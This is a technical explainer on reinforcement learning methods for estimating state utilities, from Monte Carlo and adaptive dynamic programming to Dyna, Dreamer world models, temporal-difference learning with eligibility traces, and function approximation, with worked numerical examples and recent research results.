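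Amin and colleagues compared the final system with the same model trained only on demonstrations, before it had learned from its own attempts.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | successes per hour more than doubled, failures about halved |
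| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | successes per hour more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | successes per hour doubled |

The success rate was above 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. Box assembly slowed after the first round of training, then improved in the second. In a separate test, the researchers laid out T-shirts in a way that often made the earlier model misfold them, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

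These trials show that the whole method works, but not how much of the gain came from Monte Carlo estimation. The researchers tried two other ways of training the policy on the same data, and both produced far fewer successes per hour. But both used advantages from the same kind of value network, and the researchers did not replace that network with another estimator in any trial.

The team chose the estimator because it was "simple and highly reliable", but acknowledged that a classic estimator of action utilities would be closer to optimal. The data come from human demonstrators and several versions of the robot's policy, so the network predicts their average result, which may be worse than the latest policy could achieve. The researchers also acknowledge that people still have to label episodes, correct the robot and reset the scene. The robot explores new behaviour only through random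 variation and human corrections, and it learns in batches rather than while it works.

### What happened when others changed the predictor

Monte Carlo training remained common in robotics in 2026. *V-VLAPS* (2026), for example, trains a network on whether each simulated episode succeeded and uses the network's predictions to guide a search through possible actions. Several other groups started from RECAP and changed how it predicts or uses utilities.

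One weakness of computing labels from utilities is that an advantage depends on the difference between two imperfect predictions, so a small error near the threshold can reverse the label. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to compare two moments and output the label directly. In a bowl-stacking task, the network identified 79.2 percent of the moments that people had marked as progress, compared with 71.1 percent for labels made in the style of π\*0.6. Both produced similarly few false positives. The robot then stacked bowls successfully in 90 percent of 30 trials, compared with 56.7 percent for the best earlier method. Part of this gain came from a new way of feeding the label into the policy.

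Other groups trained the value network to predict what would happen next as well as the return. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most value networks see only one image at a time, which is rarely a complete state, and that training them on a single number per moment teaches them too little about how events unfold. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a video model on about a million frames and found that its average error in predicting utility fell from 0.084 to 0.062 when it also predicted future images. That was slightly better than the 0.068 of a vision-language network like the one in π\*0.6, except that it output a single number instead of 201 probabilities. The full system beat RECAP by about 30 percentage points on the box and espresso tasks, but its policy could also see the predicted future, so the gain can't be attributed to better utilities alone.

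*PAVE* (2026) separates these effects more clearly. Replacing RECAP's value network raised scores on two simulated benchmarks from 84.7 to 87.0 and from 43.1 to 45.2. A version with the new visual features but no training on future states scored 85.5 and 44.3, so learning to predict the future added 1.5 and 0.9 points, much less than one might expect from the comparisons on real robots.

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, changes the training target. Its humanoid robot learns partly from people who take control when it is about to fail, and whose first movements are often hesitant. A Monte Carlo average includes these clumsy recoveries along with the good ones, so it can underestimate a state's utility. The researchers kept Monte Carlo training for the first stage, where they found it stable on very mixed data. For each specific task, they switched to a target that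 adds the rewards from the next 16 steps to an estimate of the utility of the state reached after them, and they gave more weight to better-than-expected results.

Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent for putting bread in a toaster. These gains came from new data as well as the new target. The method also did better on average than RECAP, but the version of RECAP tested treated nearly all human corrections as good, so the estimator wasn't the only difference between the two methods. Extending the target from 16 steps to 50 reduced success on the whiteboard from 80 to 65 percent, a difference of only three trials out of 20.

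*PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of target. Its network represents utility as a distance to the goal, and learns partly from its own later estimates and partly from the number of steps each recorded episode took to reach its end. These step counts give the distances a fixed scale.

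## Learning a model of the world and solving for the utilities

In the record of eight episodes, direct estimation gave A a utility of 0 because it did not use the link between A and B. An agent can use that link if it learns a transition model from its experience and then solves the Bellman equations for that model. This approach is usually called adaptive dynamic programming.

### Counting transitions

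The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, N(s,a), and how often each next state followed, N(s,a,s′). The estimated probability of a transition is the ratio of the two:

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

The hat marks an estimate. The agent also records the average reward for each transition. It then puts the estimated probabilities and rewards into the Bellman equations and solves them for the utilities.

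In the eight episodes, the process left A once, and it went to B with a reward of 0. The estimated probability of moving from A to B is therefore 1. The process left B eight times and the episode ended each time, with an average reward of 6/8. The equations are

U(B) = 0.75

U(A) = 0 + 1 × U(B) = 0.75

The seven episodes that started in B now contribute to the estimate for A. However, the claim that A always leads to B is still based on a single observation, and the figure of 0.75 does not reflect this.

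### Value iteration and policy iteration

The agent can solve the linear equations for a fixed policy exactly, but it has to approach the utilities of the best policy in steps. Value iteration starts from any set of utilities and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation as an update:

U(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γU(s′) ]

A sweep is one pass through all the states. Suppose a world has a single state with a reward of 1 at every step, and γ is 0.9, so the true utility is 10. Starting from an estimate of 0, the first three sweeps give 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the error falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds in general, with each sweep multiplying the largest error by γ or less. This is because the update multiplies the next state's utility by γ, and neither averaging over next states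 nor taking the best action can increase the largest error. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, however many states there are.

In policy iteration, the agent repeatedly solves the linear equations for its current policy, then switches in each state to the action that looks best one step ahead. Each round gives a better policy until no switch helps, and that policy is the best one. In a standard exercise, a car rental company moves up to five cars a night between two locations that hold up to 20 cars each, which makes 441 states. A rental earns $10 and moving a car costs $2. If the company starts by never moving cars, policy iteration finds the best policy after four rounds. Each round takes more work than a sweep of value iteration, and neither method is clearly better in general.

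Both methods need much more computation as the number of states grows. With n states and m actions, a full model has n²m probabilities, which is 4 million for 1,000 states and four actions. One sweep uses each of them once. Solving the linear equations for one policy takes on the order of n³ operations, or a billion for 1,000 states. Most actions lead to only a few possible next states, so an agent can save a lot of memory and computation by storing only the transitions it has seen. Even then, solving for all the utilities again after every real step is wasteful, because one more observation usually changes the model very little.

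### Updating only where it matters

Suppose the only reward in a maze is at the goal and all utilities start at 0. When the agent first reaches the goal, only the utility of the state just before it needs to change. Updating any other state would leave its utility at 0.

Prioritized sweeping works backwards from whatever has changed. The agent keeps a queue of states, ordered by how much an update would change each one's utility. It updates the first state in the queue, then uses the model to find the states that lead to it and adds any whose utility would now change by more than a small threshold. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, the utilities going back from the goal are 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on. In mazes, this often finds the best route five to ten times faster than updating states in random order. In 1993, Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson used it to find the shortest way to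 manoeuvre a rod around obstacles, a problem with 14,400 potential states. The method is less efficient when actions have many possible outcomes, because each update covers all of them, including the very unlikely ones.

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, learns from both real and simulated steps instead of solving the equations. After each real step, the agent learns from the result directly and also adds it to the model. It then takes several simulated steps. For each one, it picks a state and an action, gets a next state and reward from the model, and applies the same learning rule as for a real step. The first version used the adaptive critic from the pole-balancing work as its learning rule.

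*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton) tested this version in a six-by-nine maze with some squares blocked. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal, then went back to the start. The paper compared 0, 10 and 100 simulated steps per real step, averaging over 100 runs. With 100, the agent had usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Each early trip without simulated steps taught the agent only one more step of the route, counting back from the goal, while an agent with them had learned the route almost back to the start by the end of its second trip.

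Dyna reduces the real experience an agent needs but not the calculation, since an agent that takes 100 simulated steps for every real step makes 101 updates each time. It is therefore most useful where real steps are slow, expensive or dangerous. Sutton also acknowledged that the test was easy in several ways: the maze was small enough for the agent to store what it learned in tables, and the agent always knew exactly where it was.

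### How much experience a model saves

Chen and colleagues compare methods by the number of samples they need in the worst case. Their results cover worlds with a finite table of states and actions, with known rewards between 0 and 1. In the simplest setting, the agent has a simulator that it can start in any state. To estimate the utilities of a fixed policy to within ε in all n states, counting and solving takes a total number of samples on the order of

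n / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. No other method can do substantially better in the worst case. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a thousand times as many samples.

The model for a fixed policy has about n² unknown probabilities, yet the number of samples grows only in proportion to n. The utilities can still be accurate when the model is poor, because the Bellman equation uses the model only to average the utilities of the next states. Suppose a state leads to any of 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the agent has 100 samples from that state. It has never seen most of the next states, so most of its estimated probabilities are 0. But if the next states' utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the average over the samples will typically be off by only about 0.1.

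According to Chen and colleagues, methods that learn a model can need as few samples as possible, whether the agent has a simulator, gathers its own data, or has only a fixed record. Many classical methods without a model, including standard Q-learning, need more samples in some cases, but they use much less memory. It is not yet known whether a method can combine this low memory use with the lowest sample counts in all cases. These results favour learning a model when a table is feasible, but they don't establish whether the same is true for neural networks.

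### How errors in the model become errors in the utilities

For a fixed policy, Chen and colleagues derive an exact formula for the error that a wrong transition model causes:

Û − U = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)U

U and Û are lists of the true and estimated utilities, P and P̂ are tables of the true and estimated probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (P̂ − P)U is the error in the average utility of the next state. The factor (I − γP̂)⁻¹ adds up these errors, with discounting, along the paths that the estimated model predicts.

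For example, a machine might earn a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks down. If it breaks down with probability 0.1 after each step and γ is 0.9, its utility is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 5.26. An agent that estimates the probability as 0.05 calculates 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 6.90. The error of 0.05 raises the estimated utility by 31 percent because it applies at every future step. Errors in the reward also accumulate, by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ). If each reward is wrong by 0.05, the utilities can be wrong by 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and by 5 at γ = 0.99.

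When states are continuous, a small error in the predicted state can also grow from step to step. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a limit on the total error for worlds without randomness. For a policy that takes the same action everywhere, it reduces to

error in return ≤ (reward error)/(1 − γ) + γL′/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)) × (state error)

L is the largest factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step, and L′ is the most the reward can change per unit of difference. With γ = 0.9 and L′ = 1, the reward error is multiplied by 10. The state error is multiplied by about 16 if differences halve at each step (L = 0.5), and by 90 if they stay the same size (L = 1). If differences can grow by more than about 11 percent a step, the formula gives no limit. In 525 numerical tests the limit always held, but in the median test it was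 about 65 times the actual error. The limit is therefore more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting their size.

The agent's choices can worsen the effects of errors in the model, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated utility tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. The agent may discover such an error when it takes the action. Sutton blocked the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two Dyna agents that learned action utilities reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps, but the version with an adaptive critic received almost no further reward.

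A model that misses an improvement in the world can stay wrong much longer. When Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old path open, only an agent with a bonus for trying actions it hadn't taken in a long time found the shortcut. The other agents' models still had a wall there, so further simulated steps only reinforced the old path.

### Dreamer: learning utilities from imagined sequences

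An agent can't count transitions between camera images, because the exact same image hardly ever appears twice. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020, use a neural network as the model. This world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state and the reward for a given action. As in Dyna, the agent practises on simulated experience, but in sequences of many steps. An actor chooses the actions and a critic learns the state utilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the sequences start from real, recorded situations, and that the critic's estimate is used in place of all rewards after the sequence ends.

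These sequences are short. DreamerV3, the third version, imagines 15 steps at a time. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) keeps that length and the rest of DreamerV3's actor and critic training, and changes only how the model learns its latent states. For each imagined state, the critic learns to predict a target that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes as

target = r + γ[ (1 − λ)U(s′) + λ × (target for s′) ]

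Here r is the predicted reward, s′ is the next imagined state, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target depends on later imagined steps rather than on the critic's estimate for s′. Suppose r = 0, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95. If the critic's estimate for s′ is 4 and the target for s′ is 6, the new target is 0.9 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.31.

The newest version, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft without practising in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set it the task of obtaining a diamond, which requires the player to gather materials and make a series of progressively better tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Earlier agents had obtained diamonds by practising in the game. The researchers ruled this out because a half-trained robot often can't practise safely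 in the real world.

Dreamer 4 trains in three phases:

1. A network with 2 billion weights learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded play, given the players' actions.
2. The network also learns to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining or crafting a particular item.
3. The policy and the critic practise on imagined sequences, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

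In the third phase, the policy learns only from whether each advantage is positive or negative, much as in the π\*0.6 robot system. A penalty keeps it close to the imitation policy from the second phase. To keep the model from becoming over-optimistic, the researchers trained the network to predict video only on sequences drawn uniformly from the recordings. These sequences make up half of the later training data, and the other half show a player completing a task.

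The critic uses γ = 0.997. At 20 steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3 percent of its full amount, and a diamond 24,000 steps away for almost nothing. The agent therefore doesn't use its utilities to plan the whole route to the diamond. During the tests, it received a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which intermediate task to do next.

The researchers ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in new, random worlds. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond from recordings alone. An agent that imitated the same recordings, starting from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* compares Dreamer 4 with its imitation policy from the second phase to isolate the effect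 of imagined practice. The practice raised success rates and made the agent faster, and it helped most with the hardest items.

To test the world model separately, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside its simulation, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model's simulation. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Like earlier models, it also learns to match recorded observations, including details that don't affect the utilities. Other researchers train models specifically to support decisions. MuZero, which uses its model for search, learns the model together with predictions of rewards and utilities.

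A policy that improves in imagination may also move into situations the recordings don't cover. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, a system for training robot policies, addresses this by improving the model with data from the updated policy's attempts. Embo (2026), a company whose team includes people who worked on Dreamer, announced in November 2026 that it had raised $110 million to build robots that practise in imagined scenarios, but it gave no test results in the announcement.

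## Learning from the difference between successive estimates

An agent that averages returns has to wait until an episode ends, and an agent that solves the Bellman equations needs a model. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, avoids both requirements. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

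U(s) ← U(s) + α[ r + γU(s′) − U(s) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α is the step size. The expression in brackets is the TD error.

Suppose an agent's estimates are U(A) = 0.2 and U(B) = 0.75, and it moves from A to B with a reward of 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the TD error is 0 + 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, and the new estimate for A is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.255. The agent can make this update as soon as it reaches B. If the episode then ended without a reward, direct estimation with the same step size would instead lower U(A) to 0.18.

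The rule is a sampled form of the Bellman equation. Each update uses the next state that followed instead of an average over all possible next states, and the averaging happens gradually over many visits. Unlike Samuel's delta, the TD error includes the reward, and the utility of a terminal state is fixed at 0.

A driver's predictions show how the errors add up. On leaving the office, the driver expects the trip home to take 30 minutes. It is raining when the driver gets to the car, so the prediction for the whole trip rises to 40. It falls to 35 after a fast stretch of highway, rises to 40 behind a slow truck, and reaches 43 on the home street. The trip does take 43 minutes, so the changes are +10, −5, +5, +3 and, on arrival, 0. They add up to 13, the error in the first prediction. Direct estimation would correct the first prediction by some fraction of 13 after the driver got home, while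 TD learning corrects it by the same fraction of 10 as soon as the driver notices the rain.

Some signals in animal brains resemble TD errors. When monkeys were first learning that a cue predicted juice, their dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived. After training, the cells fired at the cue instead. If the juice then didn't come, the cells' activity dropped below normal.

### Why a later estimate can be a better guide than the outcome

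In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) used a board game example to defend correcting one guess with another, even when the real outcome will soon be known. In the example, a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90 percent of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the position's utility is 0.1. The player then reaches a position they have never seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and happens to win.

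A player that learns from outcomes would conclude that the new position is good, since every game that passed through it was a win. TD learning would instead move the player's estimate towards 0.1, which is better because the new position led to one from which the player usually loses, and the win was luck. TD learning would also do better after a loss, the more likely result, because 0.1 is closer to the truth than 0.

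The advantage comes from earlier experience. The outcome of a single game from the bad position has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the player has played from it 100 times, the average outcome has a typical error of only 0.03, and the new position's estimate draws on all 100 games after a single visit.

The argument assumes that the estimate for the bad position is accurate, but early in learning it often isn't. It also assumes that the rest of the game doesn't depend on how the player got there. Sutton gave a counterexample in which the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new one. TD learning would then undervalue the new position no matter how many games the player won from it, while averaging outcomes would give the right answer.

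### Between one step and the whole episode

An agent can also wait a few steps before using an estimate. The n-step return from a state is

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿU(Sₙ)

where Sₙ is the state the agent reaches after n steps. With n = 1, this is the target of the basic TD rule. If n is at least the length of the episode, no estimate is left in the formula, and the target is the full return that direct estimation uses.

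The agent can take a weighted average of the n-step returns for all n instead of choosing one n. A number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 sets the weights. The one-step return has a weight of 1 − λ, and each longer return has λ times the weight of the one before it. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the full return, which runs to the end of the episode, gets the remaining weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the basic TD rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full return. The Dreamer agents' critic learns from targets of this kind. Generalized advantage estimation, a method used in training language models, weights its terms in the same way.

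As described so far, the agent can't calculate this average until it has seen the later rewards. Eligibility traces let it learn at every step instead. Each state has a trace, which starts at 0. At every step, the agent multiplies all the traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then updates every state at once:

U(s) ← U(s) + α × (TD error) × (trace of s)

TD(λ) keeps a fading trace for each state that measures how recently and how often the agent has been there, so recently visited states get most of the credit or blame for a prediction error. The pole-balancing system of 1983 also used fading traces.

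Suppose an agent passes through states D, E and F, and the episode ends with a reward of 1. All three estimates start at 0.5, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. The TD errors for the first two steps are 0, and the last one is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The new estimates depend on λ:

| λ | U(D) | U(E) | U(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With λ = 1, each estimate moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to the final outcome of 1, exactly as in direct estimation. Sutton proved a general version of this for predictions that are weighted sums of features. Over a whole episode, TD(1) changes the weights by the same amount as the Widrow–Hoff rule, a standard supervised learning method that corrects each prediction in proportion to its error. The two match because, as in the commuter's arithmetic, the difference between a prediction and the outcome is the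 sum of all the later changes in the prediction. The agent can therefore pass each change back to the earlier predictions when it happens.

The match is exact if the agent adds up its corrections and applies them at the end of the episode, and approximate if it applies them along the way. TD(1) also spreads the calculation over the episode, and the agent doesn't have to store every prediction until the end. For episodes of up to M steps, it often needs about 1/M as much memory and computing speed.

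### The random-walk experiment

Sutton tested these methods on a random walk over seven states, A to G, arranged in a row. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The outcome is 0 at A and 1 at G, so the utility of each state between them is the probability of finishing at G, which rises from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven values of λ from 0 to 1. He measured error as the root mean square difference between the learned and true probabilities, averaged over the 100 sets.

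In one experiment, the program went through each training set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. Each average had a standard error of about 0.01, small enough to show that λ = 1 was clearly worse than the other settings. The high error at λ = 1 was surprising because the Widrow–Hoff rule, which is equivalent to λ = 1, minimizes the error on the recorded outcomes. But chance strongly affects the outcomes of only ten walks, and estimates that closely fit these chance effects predict new walks less well.

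In another experiment, the program saw each training set only once, with all estimates starting at 0.5, and Sutton tried a range of step sizes. Setting λ to 1 again gave the worst results, but the best value was now about 0.3. With λ = 0, a single walk through D, E and F to the right-hand end changes only the estimate for F, as in the table above. Repeated passes would make up for this slow spread. In later tests on a walk with 19 states, intermediate values of λ and n also worked best over the first ten episodes.

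A random walk is a favourable case for bootstrapping because the agent always knows its exact state and the future depends only on that state. The experiment shows that estimates can be better targets than outcomes under these conditions, but it doesn't give a value of λ that an agent should use elsewhere.

### When the estimates converge

Before 1988, nobody had proved that any TD method would reach the right predictions. Ian Witten had sketched a proof for his 1977 controller, but Sutton reported that the theorem appeared to be false. Sutton's own proof covers the one-step method in processes where every episode eventually ends. It shows that if the step size is small enough, the expected value of each estimate converges on the true utility, although the estimates themselves keep fluctuating as new episodes come in.

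Other researchers later proved that, with a separate estimate for each state and a fixed policy, the estimates themselves converge with probability 1. The agent must keep visiting every state, and its step sizes must shrink at the right rate. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can recover from any starting estimate, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. A step size of 1/k on the k-th visit to a state meets both conditions. A constant step size fails the second, and 1/k² shrinks too fast to meet the first. TD learning can diverge when a function approximator replaces the table of estimates, as the next section explains.

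These proofs don't specify how much experience is enough. Chen and colleagues consider a fixed policy and a simulator that can start in any state. They show that basic TD learning then needs about as many samples as learning a model and solving it, apart from logarithmic factors, so an agent can save the memory a model takes up without needing extra samples. The result requires step sizes suited to γ and the number of updates.

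### Repeated passes over a fixed record

For the record of eight episodes, TD learning gives A a utility of 0.75, the same answer as the fitted model. To see why, suppose the agent goes through the record repeatedly, adds up the corrections for each state and applies them at the end of each pass. The estimates stop changing when the corrections for each state add up to zero. The process left B eight times and earned six rewards of 1, so

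6 − 8U(B) = 0, which gives U(B) = 0.75

It left A once, with no reward, and moved to B, so

U(B) − U(A) = 0, which gives U(A) = 0.75

Direct estimation would replace U(B) in the second equation with the actual return of 0, and U(A) would be 0.

The same reasoning works for any record. If the TD errors for a state add up to zero, its estimate equals the average of the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, taken over all recorded departures from that state. This is the Bellman equation with the counted frequencies in place of the true probabilities. Sutton proved that repeated passes of TD(0) converge to this solution from any starting point if the step size is small enough. The agent therefore gets the utilities of the fitted model without building the model.

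The estimates may take many passes to converge. Starting from 0 with α = 0.1, U(B) is 0.6, 0.72 and 0.744 after the first three passes, while U(A) is only 0, 0.06 and 0.126. After 30 passes, U(A) is 0.71.

This result helps explain why TD learning did well in the random-walk experiment. Even a single pass moves the estimates towards values that predict new episodes better. Sutton noted that this doesn't prove TD learning is faster in general.

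### Bias and variance

The choice between short and long returns is usually explained as a trade-off between bias, the error that remains on average over many samples, and variance, the random scatter between samples. A full return from the current policy has no bias, but it includes the randomness of every later step. A one-step target includes the randomness of only one step, but it is biased if the next state's estimate is wrong.

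In 2000, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh put this in a formula. For updates with n-step returns,

new worst error ≤ (sampling error in the first n rewards) + γⁿ × (old worst error)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, up to 90 percent of the error in the old estimates can remain after a one-step update, compared with up to 35 percent after a ten-step update. However, the ten-step update includes the noise of ten rewards.

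Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, argue that this account is incomplete because it leaves out the variance of the estimates that the agent uses as targets. If an agent started with perfect utilities, for example, TD updates based on random rewards could only make them worse, and it isn't obvious how far this noise would build up. Pan and Schölkopf studied an agent that works in rounds, each time sampling the same number of short sequences from every state and updating its whole table. They proved that the long-run variance of its estimates is never higher than that of direct estimation with the same number of full episodes from each state.

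The reduction comes from averaging the estimates of different states. If ten sequences that start in one state lead to ten different states, the agent averages ten estimates, each based on other sequences from earlier rounds. The new estimate therefore draws on far more experience than the latest ten sequences alone. If all ten lead to the same state, the agent averages ten copies of one estimate, which gives no reduction.

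Pan and Schölkopf also compared ten rounds of one-step updates with one round of ten-step updates. Both use the same number of samples and have the same expected result, but the ten one-step rounds have equal or lower variance. The proofs assume a table of state values and fresh samples from every state. An agent moving through the world doesn't usually have such samples.

Researchers still have no general answer to how much bootstrapping an agent should use. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) bounds the error after a finite number of updates by explicit functions of n and λ, but it also cites a list of four major open problems in the field, one of which is the efficiency of bootstrapping.

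### Long delays and hidden information

One-step updates pass information about a reward back only one state per episode, as in the Dyna maze without simulated steps. A reward at the end of a 100-state corridor therefore can't affect the estimate for the first state until the hundredth trip. An agent that stores a record of the episode can avoid this delay by updating the states in reverse order, as Sutton suggested, but it has to wait until the episode ends.

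Errors travel backwards in the same way and can accumulate. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the upper bound on the accumulated error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) for one-step updates and to 1/(1 − γʰ) for h-step updates. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for one-step updates and about 10 for ten-step updates.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) looked for this effect in neural networks that learned action utilities from fixed data, in a task where the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the end. The researchers knew the true utilities, so they could measure both the actual error and the TD error. One-step learning produced large errors in the utilities. Changing its other settings didn't solve the problem, but using n-step returns helped. A small TD error shows only that neighbouring estimates agree, so it is weak evidence that the utilities are right.

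Longer returns can also introduce bias when the data come from a different policy, because the recorded rewards reflect that policy's choices, which may be worse than those of the policy the agent wants to evaluate. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) avoids this by using long sequences only to constrain its estimates. On average, the best achievable return from a state is at least what a recorded path from it earned plus the discounted best return from the path's end. The method keeps the one-step updates and adds a penalty when two estimates violate this relation. It did better than both one-step and n-step learning on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Because the relation holds only on average, applying it to single paths adds some bias when outcomes are random.

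Hidden information is a harder problem for bootstrapping, as in Sutton's example, where the bad position is good if the player reaches it from the new one. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. The learned policy's performance loss hardly changed as λ rose from 0 to 0.95, which many practitioners consider a cautious setting, then disappeared by about 0.99. The threshold depends on how long the hidden part of the state keeps affecting events, so no value of λ is safe for every environment.

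### Choosing the step size

TD learning is also sensitive to the step size. A small α makes the agent slow to correct its starting estimates, while a large α makes the estimates vary with chance outcomes in the last few episodes. If α is too large, the estimates can even diverge. In the repeated passes over the eight episodes, B gets eight corrections per pass, so with α above 0.25 its estimate overshoots by more each time.

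Theory has given limited help in choosing α, because many recommended values depend on quantities the agent doesn't know. When the estimates are stored in a table, one such quantity is the share of time the agent spends in its least-visited state. Another is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps it takes for the starting state to stop mattering.

Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, propose a schedule that uses neither. The agent decides in advance to make T updates and sets the step size for update t to

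α₀ × (1/T)^(t/T)

With T = 10,000, the step size falls to a hundredth of its initial value halfway through and to a ten-thousandth at the end. If the agent's samples are independent, α₀ can be (1 − γ)/8, and the final estimates come close to the best known balance between reducing the influence of the starting values and averaging out noise. Earlier methods that achieved this balance without using the unknown quantities had to average the estimates from many updates.

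Real experience comes as one sequence in which each state depends on the last. For this case, Li and colleagues add a small pull towards zero to each update, which again removes the need to know either quantity in advance. But the guarantee is much weaker. The limit on the error grows exponentially with the mixing time, which the researchers suspect is a weakness of their proof rather than of the method. The constants in the proof also make α₀ so small that the guarantee applies only after more than ten trillion updates. An agent's designer still has to find a good step size by trial and error.

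## Estimating the utility of states never visited

A table of utilities stores one number for each state, and the agent has to visit a state to learn its number. A table for backgammon's 10²⁰ or so states would need 800 billion gigabytes at eight bytes per state. An agent that saw a million new positions every second would take about three million years to see each one once. The convergence proofs for tables also assume that the agent keeps revisiting every state.

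In a world this large, an agent needs a function approximator, which is a formula with adjustable weights that gives a utility for any state. It has far fewer weights than there are states, so changing one weight alters the estimates for many states. The agent can therefore apply what it learns in one state to others it has never visited, but correcting one estimate may make others less accurate.

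### From tables to formulas

The simplest approximator puts similar states into groups and keeps one estimate per group. Suppose an agent walks randomly along a row of 1,000 states, and each move takes it up to 100 places left or right. Leaving the row on the left earns −1 and leaving it on the right earns +1. The true utilities rise from left to right in almost a straight line. With ten groups of 100 states, the learned utilities form a staircase. Each group's estimate is pulled towards the utilities of the states the agent visits most. In the leftmost group, the agent visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1, so the estimate is closer to the true utility of state 100.

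A weighted sum of features, like Samuel's scoring formula for checkers, is more flexible:

Û(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Each f is a feature, a number that describes some aspect of the state, and each w is a weight that the agent learns. A table is a special case with one feature per state, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others.

Like Samuel's formula, a weighted sum can't capture combinations of features, so it works poorly for a pole balanced on a cart. Fast rotation to the right is dangerous if the pole already leans right, but good if it leans left, because the pole is then returning to upright. A designer can add a feature that combines angle and speed, but has to know that the combination matters.

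A neural network can learn such combinations. In the standard design of the early 1990s, the inputs feed a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The output units do the same with the hidden units' results. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, although training may not find the right weights.

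### The update for the weights

With a function approximator, the temporal-difference rule changes the weights instead of a table entry:

w ← w + α[ r + γÛ(s′) − Û(s) ] ∇Û(s)

Here w is the list of weights. The gradient, ∇Û(s), lists how fast the estimate for s changes with each weight. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of features, so each weight changes by the product of the step size, the TD error, and that weight's feature.

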